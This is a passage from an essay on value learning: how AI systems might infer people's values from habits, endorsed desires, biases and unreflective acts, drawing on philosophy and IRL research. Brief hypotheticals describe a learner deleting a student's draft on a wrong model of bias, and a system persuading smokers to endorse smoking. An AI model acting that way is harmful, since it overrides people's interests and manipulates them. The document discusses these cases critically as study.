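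In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, the analyst decides which choices to exclude. They want the analyst to state each exclusion openly and justify it with objective evidence where possible. If a situation only seems to impair clear thinking, the analyst may call it provisionally suspect, and anyone who disagrees can check whether the conclusion changes when choices made in that situation are included again. A person's statement that they misunderstood the options can count as evidence. If almost all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, the analyst may have to use the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

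In value learning, the designer or the learner would take the analyst's place. A learner that could exclude any choice without justification could reach almost any conclusion about the smoker, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to exclude a choice. What a person does most often may be a poor guide to what they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel warn that there are many ways to count choices, and that people may decide best in an unusual situation. The pantry's owner might eat crisps every evening and shop once a week, so a simple count would favour eating crisps by seven to one.

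Bernheim and Rangel's rule is not quite an endorsement test. Under it, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, but not if they understood them and chose against their own better judgement. An alcoholic who clearly sees the consequences of the next drink and drinks it with regret may have made no mistake in this sense. Bernheim and Rangel say in a footnote that impairments that prevent people from carrying out their intentions could also be relevant. Counting those impairments would bring the rule closer to Frankfurt's and Watson's views.

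### A learner with two reward functions

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, builds the idea into a learning algorithm. He uses a dual-system model, in which a fast automatic system 1 and a slow deliberate system 2 jointly produce each choice. Each system has its own reward function, $r_1$ or $r_2$. System 1 proposes the action $a^*$ that scores highest on $r_1$, and choosing anything else takes effort. The person picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

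$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,[\,r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\,]$$

The bracket is system 1's loss when the person does $a$ instead of $a^*$, and $\psi$ is the effort required per unit of that loss.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while the kale is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Eating the donut requires no self-control, so its total value is −1. Choosing the kale does require self-control, which reduces its total value by $\psi$ to $1 - \psi$. The dieter therefore chooses kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

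Now suppose that the dieter chooses today but eats the snack tomorrow. Both systems discount the delayed rewards, but system 1 discounts them more. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the fractions of a reward's value that remain after a day's delay, the donut is worth $-\gamma_2$ and the kale $\gamma_2 - \psi\gamma_1$. Kale wins if

$$\psi \le 2\,\frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_1}$$

With the discount factors that Peysakhovich uses later in the paper, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, this threshold is 3.3. A dieter with $\psi = 3$ eats the donut when choosing for today, because the donut is worth −1 and the kale −2. When choosing for tomorrow, the same dieter commits to kale if a binding commitment is available, because the donut is worth −0.99 and the kale −0.81. No one with a single stable reward function and a constant discount rate would switch like this.

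Peysakhovich then simulates a longer problem. A person moves one square at a time on a grid that contains a donut and a smoothie, and reaching either ends the game. He sets $\psi$ to 5, so self-control is harder than in the last example. When the simulated person starts close to the donut, they eat it. When they start further away, they take a longer route than necessary to the smoothie so that the donut is never too close.

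The length of the detour depends on how the model calculates the cost of self-control. The "naive" version calculates the cost of each step as if all later steps would follow system 1's preferences, while the "sophisticated" version uses the steps the person will actually take. The naive version produces a wide detour. In the sophisticated version, the person passes exactly one square away from the donut. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is probably more realistic, but leaves the question to experiments.

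For the learning experiment, he generated 50 routes from each starting square for both versions and gave the learners the true discount factors. Ordinary IRL, which assumes a single rational planner, inferred that both kinds of simulated person liked donuts, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why someone who started next to the donut ate it. A system relying on this result would offer such a person a donut rather than nothing.

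A dual-system learner that assumed the correct version attributed the liking for donuts to system 1 alone. Peysakhovich also tested learners that assumed the wrong version. One that assumed the sophisticated version still ranked the preferences correctly on data from the naive version, but one that assumed the naive version failed on data from the sophisticated version, just as ordinary IRL did. A designer therefore needs to know quite a lot about how self-control works to benefit from the method, even with plentiful data.

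These results are limited evidence about people because Peysakhovich simulated all the data. When the learner succeeded, it was fitting the same kind of model that had generated the routes. Real people would also be learning as they went, and their automatic responses may rely on stored values, whereas both simulated systems plan ahead. Fitting the model was difficult even on a small grid, and methods that improved their estimate in small steps produced very poor answers.

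Even a perfect fit would show only that there were two reward functions. Peysakhovich states that judging whether an intervention helps the person requires assuming that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Someone who thought that people properly appreciate donuts only when one is in front of them could use the same two functions to recommend the donut. Other critics doubt that people have anything like a rational inner planner whose preferences a learner could recover.

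### Whether endorsement needs endorsing

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is just another desire. If people can be indifferent to which of their first-order desires wins, they can be just as indifferent about their second-order ones. A smoker might want her concern for her health to win, but also be tired of feeling so anxious and want that concern to influence her less. A third-order desire could settle the conflict only if something gave it authority over the second-order ones, and the same problem would arise at every higher level.

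Frankfurt anticipated this, and argues that people can end the series without doing so arbitrarily by committing themselves decisively to a desire. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on work has already decided that there is nothing further to ask about it. Watson replies that Frankfurt is either arbitrarily refusing to continue the series or giving up his original theory. If decisive commitment makes a desire someone's own, the person could commit directly to a course of action without needing second-order desires. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer Watson's version.

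Watson tries to end the regress by arguing that people can step back from some of their values only by relying on others, and cannot step back from all of them at once. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this only moves the regress from desires to "rational" values, because Watson gives no reason to think those values are the right ones.

The regress is less of a problem for value learning than for a theory of free will, because a learner only needs to find a point after which further questions stop changing the answer. It doesn't have to prove that someone's values are correct. If the smoker says she wants to quit, and on reflection is glad that she wants to, asking a third time will probably add little. Sometimes the answers will keep changing, and Frankfurt accepts that people with unresolved conflicts may have no second-order volition at all. The learner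 then has no endorsement to act on, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the person.

### Endorsement that is self-deceived or instilled

People can also be wrong about what they endorse. Frankfurt says that there is as much room for self-deception about second-order desires as about first-order ones. Watson describes desires that temporarily "colour" a person's judgement. A drinker may sincerely judge at midnight that another drink is well worth having, even though they thought the opposite at noon and will think it again the next morning. A learner could deal with this by collecting a person's judgements at several times and discarding those that come and go with the desire.

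Lasting self-deception is much harder to deal with. Watson's requirement that the moment be non-self-deceptive excludes it by definition, but doesn't help an observer recognise such a moment. A person's answer may also depend on the question. Religious believers might sincerely say both that they do not want to doubt their faith and that they want to know the truth, whatever it is.

The other worry is that someone else may have instilled the endorsement. Watson addresses part of this problem with the example of someone who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong and still feels guilty at the thought of it, but no longer sees any justification for staying married. Although this person may say that "divorce is wicked", Watson classes the aversion with hunger and anger, as a desire independent of the person's judgement. A learner that followed Watson would not treat every moral-sounding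 statement as a value.

His answer fails when the upbringing has also shaped the judgement. Watson also describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no reason to act on them. A learner that counted only what the man endorsed would help him suppress these desires for the rest of his life. Caplan's point about gay teenagers who would take a pill to change their attractions applies here.

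One possible reply is that Watson's valuational system produces judgements only when combined with factual beliefs, and the man's belief about the devil is one of these. The learner could try to infer what he would think of his desires if he did not hold it. But it would then be acting on a hypothetical endorsement that the man rejects, and whoever decided which of his beliefs were false would have a great deal of power over him. Bernheim and Rangel's requirement to state and defend each exclusion would at least let others see how that power was used.

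Frankfurt is less concerned about where endorsement comes from. He allows people to form second-order volitions on any basis, even capriciously. In a footnote, he imagines that someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's drug use.

This view may be a reasonable account of responsibility, but it would be a risky rule for a learning system that can influence the people it learns from. Such a system could increase the share of behaviour that people endorse by helping unwilling smokers to quit, or by persuading them to be happy about smoking. Designers could rule out the second method by using only what people endorsed before they encountered the system. But then if someone came to love jazz because the system had recommended it, the system would never count that new preference.

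## The view that habits are evidence of values once their formation is modelled

A learner that counted only endorsed behaviour would discard most habits. Some researchers would keep them, because the causes of a habit may be evidence of what the person values. A commuter who turns left at the church every morning probably started doing so because it was the quickest way to work. The habit may still be evidence of that reason long after the commuter has stopped thinking about it, and even after a new road has made the turn pointless.

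On this view, a learner should work out what must have been rewarding in the past for the habit to form, rather than read the left turn as a current preference, as a Boltzmann learner does, or discard it as thoughtless. In IRL, this means replacing the rational planner with one that acquires habits, then searching for a reward function as before. The learner would infer that the commuter wants to get to work quickly, rather than that they like the church, and would therefore suggest the new road.

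The same approach would have worked for the agent that bought five bags of crisps after coming to find them disgusting. A learner that knew how stored values change would take the five purchases as evidence that the agent had once liked crisps, and the fact that it then stopped buying them as evidence that it no longer did.

### What people learn from their own habits

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people already treat their own habits in roughly this way. To rationalise, in his sense, is to act first, then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. People often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires. Psychologists usually regard this as a mistake, and some experiments make it look like one. In one that Cushman describes, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holidays in Thailand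 and Greece. Participants' preferences then shifted towards the place they thought they had chosen.

Cushman thinks the tendency is useful on average, because instincts, habits and social norms, as well as reasoning, often lead people to act sensibly. His simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then explains its action by a belief that heights are dangerous, the explanation is wrong, but the belief is true and worth having. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". He notes that the tendency approximates inverse planning, the psychologists' counterpart of IRL, in which an observer asks which beliefs and desires would have made an act rational.

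A learner that modelled habits would do for people what Cushman says they do for themselves when they rationalise. He says that rationalisation constructs new desires rather than revealing hidden ones, and that these new desires are useful because habits and instincts serve the same ultimate purpose as reasoning, which he takes to be biological fitness. Fitness is a poor standard for the smart pantry. A strong appetite for fat and salt probably helped people survive when both were scarce, but a learner that built a desire out of it would keep ordering large bags of crisps.

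Rationalisation also does harm when the act was an error. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room. Rationalising the walk would mean deciding that the cookies were unwanted or that they were in the living room. He accepts that this would only spread the error, so his argument depends on how much puzzling behaviour comes from useful habits rather than slips. In the holiday experiment, participants had made no choice, so rationalising it could not teach them anything.

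Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. If so, it is a doubtful model for a system that needs to learn accurately what people value. The infant's case also involves instinct, which reflects lessons from before the infant was born. Habits, by contrast, form within a person's lifetime, and the person may remember well why a habit began. An AI system that arrives years later has no such memory, so it could gain more from studying the habit than the person would.

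Cushman's account is also a problem for the endorsement view. If people adjust their desires to fit what they have done, then what they say they endorse is partly a product of their habits. Someone who has smoked for twenty years may sincerely say that cigarettes are worth the risk because that belief makes sense of their smoking. A learner that treated the smoking and the statement as independent evidence would count some of the same evidence twice.

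### The commuter who ignored a shortcut

Most people can recognise a habit, but they don't always allow for it when predicting what someone will do. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 people a map on which a commuter travelled between work and home by the shortest open path. Some participants watched two trips and others watched eight. A shortcut then opened, and participants predicted which way the commuter would go. Of those who had watched two trips, 94 per cent expected the commuter to take the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent of those who had watched eight.

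The researchers then told everyone that the commuter had kept to the old route and asked why. Habit, or a related word such as "routine" or "autopilot", came up in 43 per cent of explanations after two trips and 57 per cent after eight. Participants probably expected people to plan more than they do. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

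Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the commuter's choice should tell a learner. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the learner starts with a 20 per cent probability that the commuter likes the old route for its own sake, perhaps for the view. A commuter who likes it keeps to it with probability 0.95. One who doesn't may keep to it anyway out of habit, with probability 0.3 after a few trips and 0.5 after many. If the commuter ignores the shortcut after a few trips, then

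$$P(\text{likes it}\mid\text{keeps to it}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.44$$

After many trips, 0.5 replaces 0.3 and the answer is 0.32. The table also includes a learner that doesn't model habits. This learner assumes that a commuter with no liking for the old route would miss the shortcut only 5 per cent of the time.

| What the learner assumes | Chance of keeping to the old route without liking it | Probability of liking it, if the commuter keeps to it | Probability of liking it, if the commuter takes the shortcut |
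|---|---|---|---|
| No habit, only occasional slips | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Habit after a few trips | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Habit after many trips | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The learner without a concept of habit assigns a fairly high probability to the commuter loving the old route. The learners that model habit assign a lower probability, which is justified because the more likely it is that the commuter is acting from habit, the less taking the route reveals about whether they like it. Breaking a habit is strong evidence of preference under any of these assumptions.

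If a habit persists from one day to the next, ten days on the old route provide little more evidence than the first day, and the probability that the commuter likes the route should stay near 0.32. A learner that treated the ten days as independent choices, each with the "many trips" numbers, would become more than 99 per cent sure that the commuter liked it.

The trips before the shortcut opened are better evidence of what the commuter values. Before then, the commuter always chose the shorter route over a longer one, which suggests a wish to get home quickly. Someone who saw only the later trips might infer a preference for long drives.

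Gershman and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment. They told 51 people that a man named Bob might have formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to use the shortcut after between 5 and 100 days of commuting. The more days he had commuted, the more likely people thought he was to keep to the old route, though the predicted chance levelled off at about a half. When the researchers asked 33 other people without mentioning habits, the number of days made no significant difference to the answers. So people know that repetition builds habits, but may not apply this to driving unless something reminds them.

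Participants applied this reasoning more readily in the later experiments, which involved doors. In these, a man starts a new job and learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case people leaned towards expecting him to turn it the wrong way despite the warning. When he had the wrong habit, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes when he had a meeting on his mind than when he was not distracted.

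Other participants read that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. When he turned the knob the same way at home, 32 of 41 people explained the mistake as habit and one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. When the mistake went against his habit, most called it an accident, but five suspected he had meant it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame was 48 when the act fitted his habit and 69 when it didn't. Participants also blamed him less when he was distracted, but being in a hurry made no difference. In a follow-up, people who explained the mistake as habit blamed him less than those who called it an accident.

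These experiments are about how people interpret habits and do not show that the interpretations are right. But the participants reasoned much as they should on this view. Knowing how the man's doors worked at home made them less inclined to infer from the jammed door that he wanted his colleague stuck in the office.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

A learner can infer values from habits if its model of the person includes the ways in which people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value.

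The simulated people in their model discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away keeps only a fraction of its value:

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

Here $k$ sets how strongly the person discounts. This formula produces changes of mind. Suppose, with made-up values, that $k = 1$ and that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 in total and the donut 4. For someone six steps from the donut shop and nine from the café, the discounted values are about 0.93 for the café and 0.68 for the donut, so they set off for the café. If the route passes the donut shop, the donut is worth 7 at its door and the café, now three steps away, is worth 2.1, so they go in for the donut.

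Evans and colleagues call people "naive" if they don't foresee this reversal and "sophisticated" if they do. (Peysakhovich uses the same words for a different distinction.) In their example, naive Alice heads for the café and ends up eating donuts. Sophisticated Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer road that avoids the donut shop.

The learner starts with many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, amount of random error, and naivety or sophistication. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the route it observed. Alice's route makes most sense if she is naive and likes the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donut shop. Otherwise the learner has to attribute her route to a lot of random error. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she hoped to eat there.

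In a third case, the learner was given three trips by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café after a detour. A learner that ignored temptation would infer a preference for donuts and treat the café trip as an error. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a 59 per cent probability to the person preferring the café.

The researchers compared these results with human judgement. People who had already seen evidence that the diner preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Without that evidence, people's three most likely explanations matched the learner's, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. After seeing the three trips, 54 per cent of 50 people thought that the diner preferred the café (margin of error 7 points).

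That last figure is close to an even split, but if people simply counted visits, one would expect general agreement on donuts. Human judges are a questionable standard, since Gershman and colleagues found them reluctant to attribute a commuter's route to habit. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. Their model also leaves out habits. Alice and Beth both work out the consequences of every step, so the learner would draw wrong inferences about the preferences of a person who walked into the donut shop only out of habit.

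### Watching someone learn

Work on people who are still learning comes closer to modelling habits. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who start without knowing what is good, try actions, and update a stored value for each one. One of the update rules was a version of Q-learning. The observing system was given the rule and used it to infer the simulated people's preferences from changes in their behaviour.

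In the simplest example, a person can press one of two buttons. The left button gives an apple and the right one a banana, but sometimes the machine swaps them. If it swaps them half the time, both buttons are equally likely to give an apple, so someone who fully understood the machine would press at random and reveal nothing about which fruit they liked.

Someone still learning gives themselves away. Say the first press of the left button happens to produce an apple. If the person likes apples, the left button's stored value might rise from 0 to 1, and if they dislike apples it might fall to −1. With a Boltzmann $\beta$ of 2, the apple-lover presses left again 88 per cent of the time and the other person only 12 per cent. An observer who began with no idea which fruit the person preferred would be 88 per cent sure after seeing one repeat. (These stored values are again only illustrative.)

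Giles and Chan found a similar effect in some larger simulations but not others. On a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible reward functions, people who were still learning revealed more than people with settled behaviour when $\beta$ was 2, but less when it was 10. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learning person's behaviour was settled, the probability it gave the true reward function was barely above the initial 4 per cent after 181 rounds. Its errors were worst in the early rounds, when the person's behaviour was furthest from settled. Assuming roughly the right kind of learning was usually enough, even when the details were wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem.

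These results support modelling how habits form, but the simulated observer watched from the first round and knew the initial stored values. An AI assistant usually meets people whose habits are decades old, and it may have no record of the early choices that would have revealed the most.

### The cost of a wrong model

Habits and biases cause problems for ordinary IRL, but a learner that models them correctly can benefit from them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) altered the standard equation for rational planning to simulate people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses, or irrational in some other way. They then measured how well a learner that knew the type of irrationality could identify the true reward function. In small random environments, every type but one revealed more about the reward function, at some level of severity, than perfect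 rationality did. The exception was a bias based on how people perceive gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges into the next lane in much the same way whether they care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them, but if it matters a lot they swerve off the road to overtake. Bad planning makes the difference in preferences visible. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss:

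$$-\ln P(\theta^*)$$

where $P(\theta^*)$ is the probability that the learner ends up giving to the true reward function. With four possible reward functions, a learner that has found out nothing scores $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The learner scored 1.38 with the far-sighted driver and 0.69 with the short-sighted one, which is about the same as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

The benefit depends on having a good model. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann learner for people who were irrational in other ways, it often did worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner with a wrong model can become confidently mistaken. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the initial guess has a log loss of 4.2, where lower is better. A learner that assigns the true function a one-in-a-thousand chance has a log loss of 6.9. In one of their examples, a short-sighted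 person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

An approximate model was often good enough. Learners that knew the type of irrationality but not its severity frequently beat the Boltzmann learner, as did those that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for modelling habits, since nobody knows exactly how a particular person's habits formed. But Chan and colleagues did not study habits, which can reflect what was rewarding years ago, while a short-sighted driver still responds to what is rewarding now.

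*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what can go wrong when a designer picks the wrong bias. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that modelled students as overvaluing short-term pleasures might conclude instead that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

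Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what those people wanted. Behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward function, so they had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the true rewards were known for some of the tasks or that people plan almost optimally.

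The researchers measured the share of the available reward a system would collect if it acted on the reward function it had inferred. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, the share was 67 per cent for a network trained to assume optimal planning and 80 per cent for one trained to assume the Boltzmann model. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards raised the share to about 90 per cent. Starting from near-optimal planning, without any known rewards, gave about 86 per cent. With neither known rewards nor that starting point, the share was close to zero.

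The network's inaccuracy cancelled much of this gain. For people who were biased but made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimal behaviour still collected between 88 and 99 per cent, more than the learned planner did. The exact planner did badly on several kinds of people who did make random errors, collecting only 9 per cent in two cases. Shah and colleagues suggest combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

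The assumption that people plan alike across similar tasks is especially doubtful for habits. Someone may drive to work out of habit but plan carefully when driving to a wedding, and a learner could easily class both as driving. The known rewards would also be hard to obtain. All these systems learned from simulated people, whose true reward functions the researchers had written themselves. Chan and colleagues chose simulation partly because they couldn't see how to establish a real person's reward function well enough to check a learner's answer.

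### Habits that store no values

Modelling how habits form tells a learner about values only if value had something to do with it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose a computational model in which it doesn't. A habit grows stronger each time the person performs the action, and the outcome plays no part. A simple rule of this kind would be

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,1 - H(s,a)\,]$$

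where $H(s,a)$ is the strength of the habit of doing $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it grows. Unlike the rule for Q-learning, this one does not contain a reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the strength starts at zero, it reaches 0.36 after two trips along a road and 0.83 after eight, whether the trips were delightful or miserable.

The two rules can lead a learner to opposite conclusions. Under Q-learning, five disgusting bags of crisps were enough to end the button-pressing. If repetition alone builds habits, each of those bags would have strengthened the habit. A learner that assumed Q-learning would treat a habit's survival as evidence that the habit still brought some reward. If the person's habits actually formed by repetition, the learner would become more confident of this the longer a bad habit lasted.

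The idea that repetition is enough to form a habit has a long history in psychology. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace it from William James and Edward Thorndike to recent work. They say it is hard to reconcile with the now common practice of equating habits with model-free reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how much weight the objection deserves. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) notes that the researchers used a computer simulation and did not test living creatures. A simulation can show that habits might form without stored values, but not that human habits do. The article also suggests a way to test the idea. If habits depended mainly on value, teaching someone that an outcome has become worse should be enough to change the habit. Experiments that make an outcome unwanted and then measure whether the action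 continues provide direct evidence on this.

Even if Miller and colleagues are right, habits could still be indirect evidence of values. Wood and colleagues tie habits to rewarded actions, though they say in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that a habit, once formed, runs independently of goals. A person has to repeat an action often enough for a habit to form, and in many cases they repeat it because they want the result. The habit would then reflect how often they chose the action, which is usually somewhat related to how much they liked it.

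The connection between habits and values fails when people had little choice. Suppose two drivers have each taken the coast road two hundred times, one for the view and the other because the inland road was closed. If repetition builds habits, theirs will be equally strong when the inland road reopens, and both may stay on the coast road for a while. A learner could tell them apart only by knowing which roads were open at the time. The pantry's owner is in much the same position as the second driver if the habit of eating from large bags formed after the machine began to order them.

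On this view, the useful evidence for a learner is in the choices that came before the habit. The commuter's early trips, made with a slower route available, would still be evidence of the commuter's preferences, but a strong habit with no known history would be very weak evidence.

### Whether past reward is the right thing to serve

If habits store past rewards and a learner could recover those rewards perfectly, the learner would know something about the person's inborn reward function, in Butlin's narrow sense of the term. Butlin asks whether an AI system should try to satisfy that function. He judges any set of values by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

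His first argument in favour is that this function is fundamental, whereas people have to learn to value ice cream, books, sport and particular friends. If social rewards require real relationships, a life rich in reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, which many philosophers think make a life go better. Psychologists find that people are motivated to learn and explore for their own sake, and some researchers propose that this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding.

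Butlin's doubts begin with where reward comes from. In the standard theory, an agent receives reward from its environment, but people's brains generate their own reward signals from what they see, taste and feel. On one interpretation, the "agent" in the theory is therefore only a part of the brain, and electrical stimulation could give it a life full of reward. Most people would not want that life. If pleasure and reward are the same thing, a pleasant enough simulation would likewise be ideal. He adds that the theory may be a poor model of human choice altogether, in which case people have no reward function for a learner to find.

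Tracing habits back to basic rewards may also miss what people care about. Someone who has phoned the same friend every Sunday for thirty years presumably started because company is rewarding. A system that served only that basic reward could replace the friend with anyone equally pleasant, even though the person has learned to value this particular friend.

Beren, a blogger who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, goes further in a post he calls speculative and almost certainly wrong in places. He agrees that much behaviour consists of stored responses that worked in the past, and points out that these responses need not be consistent with one another. But he thinks that once people are fed and safe, basic rewards give them little guidance, and that most human values are concepts people pick up through language and from others. If he is right, modelling how rewards build habits would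 explain much more about why someone eats lunch at noon than about why they sing in a choir at weekends.

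## The view that unreflective action can show values better than deliberation does

A learner that models how habits form still treats them as indirect evidence that it must interpret. But some philosophers and psychologists think that unreflective behaviour can be better evidence of a person's values than their considered judgement, because people can misunderstand their own values.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

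The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's novel about Huckleberry Finn, a white boy in the slave-owning American South. Huck rafts down a river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to do it. When the opportunity comes, he can't go through with it. He decides he is weak-willed and gives up on being good.

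Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls this "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, usually by doing something worse than one intended, but Huck does something better. A learner that followed Frankfurt's account of endorsement would probably help him hand Jim over, since the desire to do so is the one Huck wants to act on.

Arpaly calls Huck "a good boy with imperfect knowledge" and argues that he acts for a good reason without knowing it. On the raft he keeps noticing that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and superstitions. He never thinks this through, but it changes how he behaves, and he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. His reluctance to turn Jim in comes largely from seeing him as a person, which is also what makes helping him right. His stated judgement rests on a false view that he absorbed from his society.

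This depends on why Huck is reluctant. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck is merely squeamish. Arpaly accepts that Huck would deserve no praise if an instinct stopped him, like the fondness people have for animals with big eyes, because he would not be acting for a reason. A learner that observed only Huck's silence could not tell which account was right.

Arpaly also requires the concern to be deep. Joseph Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime, which he blamed on tiredness and usually overcame with ease. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve little credit, because his compassion was so easy to suppress, whereas Huck does not need to be tired or drunk to help Jim.

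Arpaly suggests three rough signs of how deeply someone cares about a thing: what they feel about it, how readily they notice it, and how much it takes to stop them acting for its sake. These signs would be useful to a learner, but an addict's craving could produce all three. Smokers feel strongly about cigarettes, notice them readily and can be very hard to stop. A learner would therefore need some other way to distinguish craving from caring. The problem matters less for praise and blame, which Arpaly was writing about.

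### Whether the argument relies on approving of the act

Modern readers are glad that Huck helped Jim, which may be why they think the act shows his real values. Psychologists have found that people tend to reason this way. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports that people's beliefs about what someone values depend on whether they themselves think the person's behaviour is good or bad. In related experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered good.

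Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of those experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed and judged how far each change reflected the person's true self. In one experiment, they gave higher ratings to changes for the better than to changes for the worse. This difference accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in one set of answers, compared with 39 per cent in the original. In the other, liberals saw the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives saw it in changes towards conservative ones. This effect accounted for 35 per cent of the variation, compared with 4 per cent in the original.

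So designers who disagreed about morality could watch the same person and infer opposite values. In Watson's example, a man thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work. A liberal designer might see the desires as the man's real values and the belief as something his upbringing had imposed, while a conservative designer might think the reverse.

One way to test the argument is to consider a spontaneous act that most people think is bad. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when someone of a different race approaches. They are Huck's opposite, with good stated views and bad unreflective behaviour. If quick acts reveal values better than considered opinions do, these pedestrians value avoiding people of other races, and an app that planned their walks should help them do it. Automatic group bias also affects what people do on Facebook.

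Arpaly does not exempt such people. She doubts that they deserve blame only for poor self-control, and her account of blame mirrors her account of praise. This is a fair reply to the charge that she counts only the acts she likes, but it means that a learner could not promote everything it found in unreflective behaviour.

Whether we approve of an act seems to matter more for deciding what to promote than for working out what moved the person. An observer could establish that Huck responds to Jim's company, and the pedestrian to skin colour, without approving of either response. Whether either response belongs to the "real" person is a separate and perhaps pointless question. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves.

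### Fluent acts and acts without a goal

People act for reasons without deliberating all the time, usually in less dramatic cases than Huck's. Railton (2009), in *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency*, argues that they must be able to, because deliberating is itself something people do. If every act done for a reason needed deliberation first, each deliberation would need another before it, and nobody could start. Competent people therefore have to respond to many reasons without deliberating first.

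Someone who lowers their voice when a friend looks upset probably didn't decide to, and may not remember doing it. Yet the behaviour closely follows the friend's mood and would stop if the friend cheered up. A learner that recorded only deliberate kindnesses, such as birthday presents, would miss much of the evidence that this person cares about their friend.

Fluency does not show that a person's goal is good, because a practised pickpocket is fluent too. It also doesn't show that the person still has the goal, since a habit can run just as smoothly after its purpose has gone. Railton's argument shows that a lack of deliberation is not a reason to discard an act as evidence of someone's values, but it does not show that fluent acts are better evidence than deliberation.

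Other unreflective acts are intentional and express an attitude, but serve no goal. Hursthouse (1991) calls these "arational actions" in a paper of that name. For example, a parent ruffles a child's hair out of affection, or someone in a rage tears at a photograph of a person they hate. Hursthouse uses such cases against the standard philosophical account, on which people act intentionally because they want something and believe the act will help them get it.

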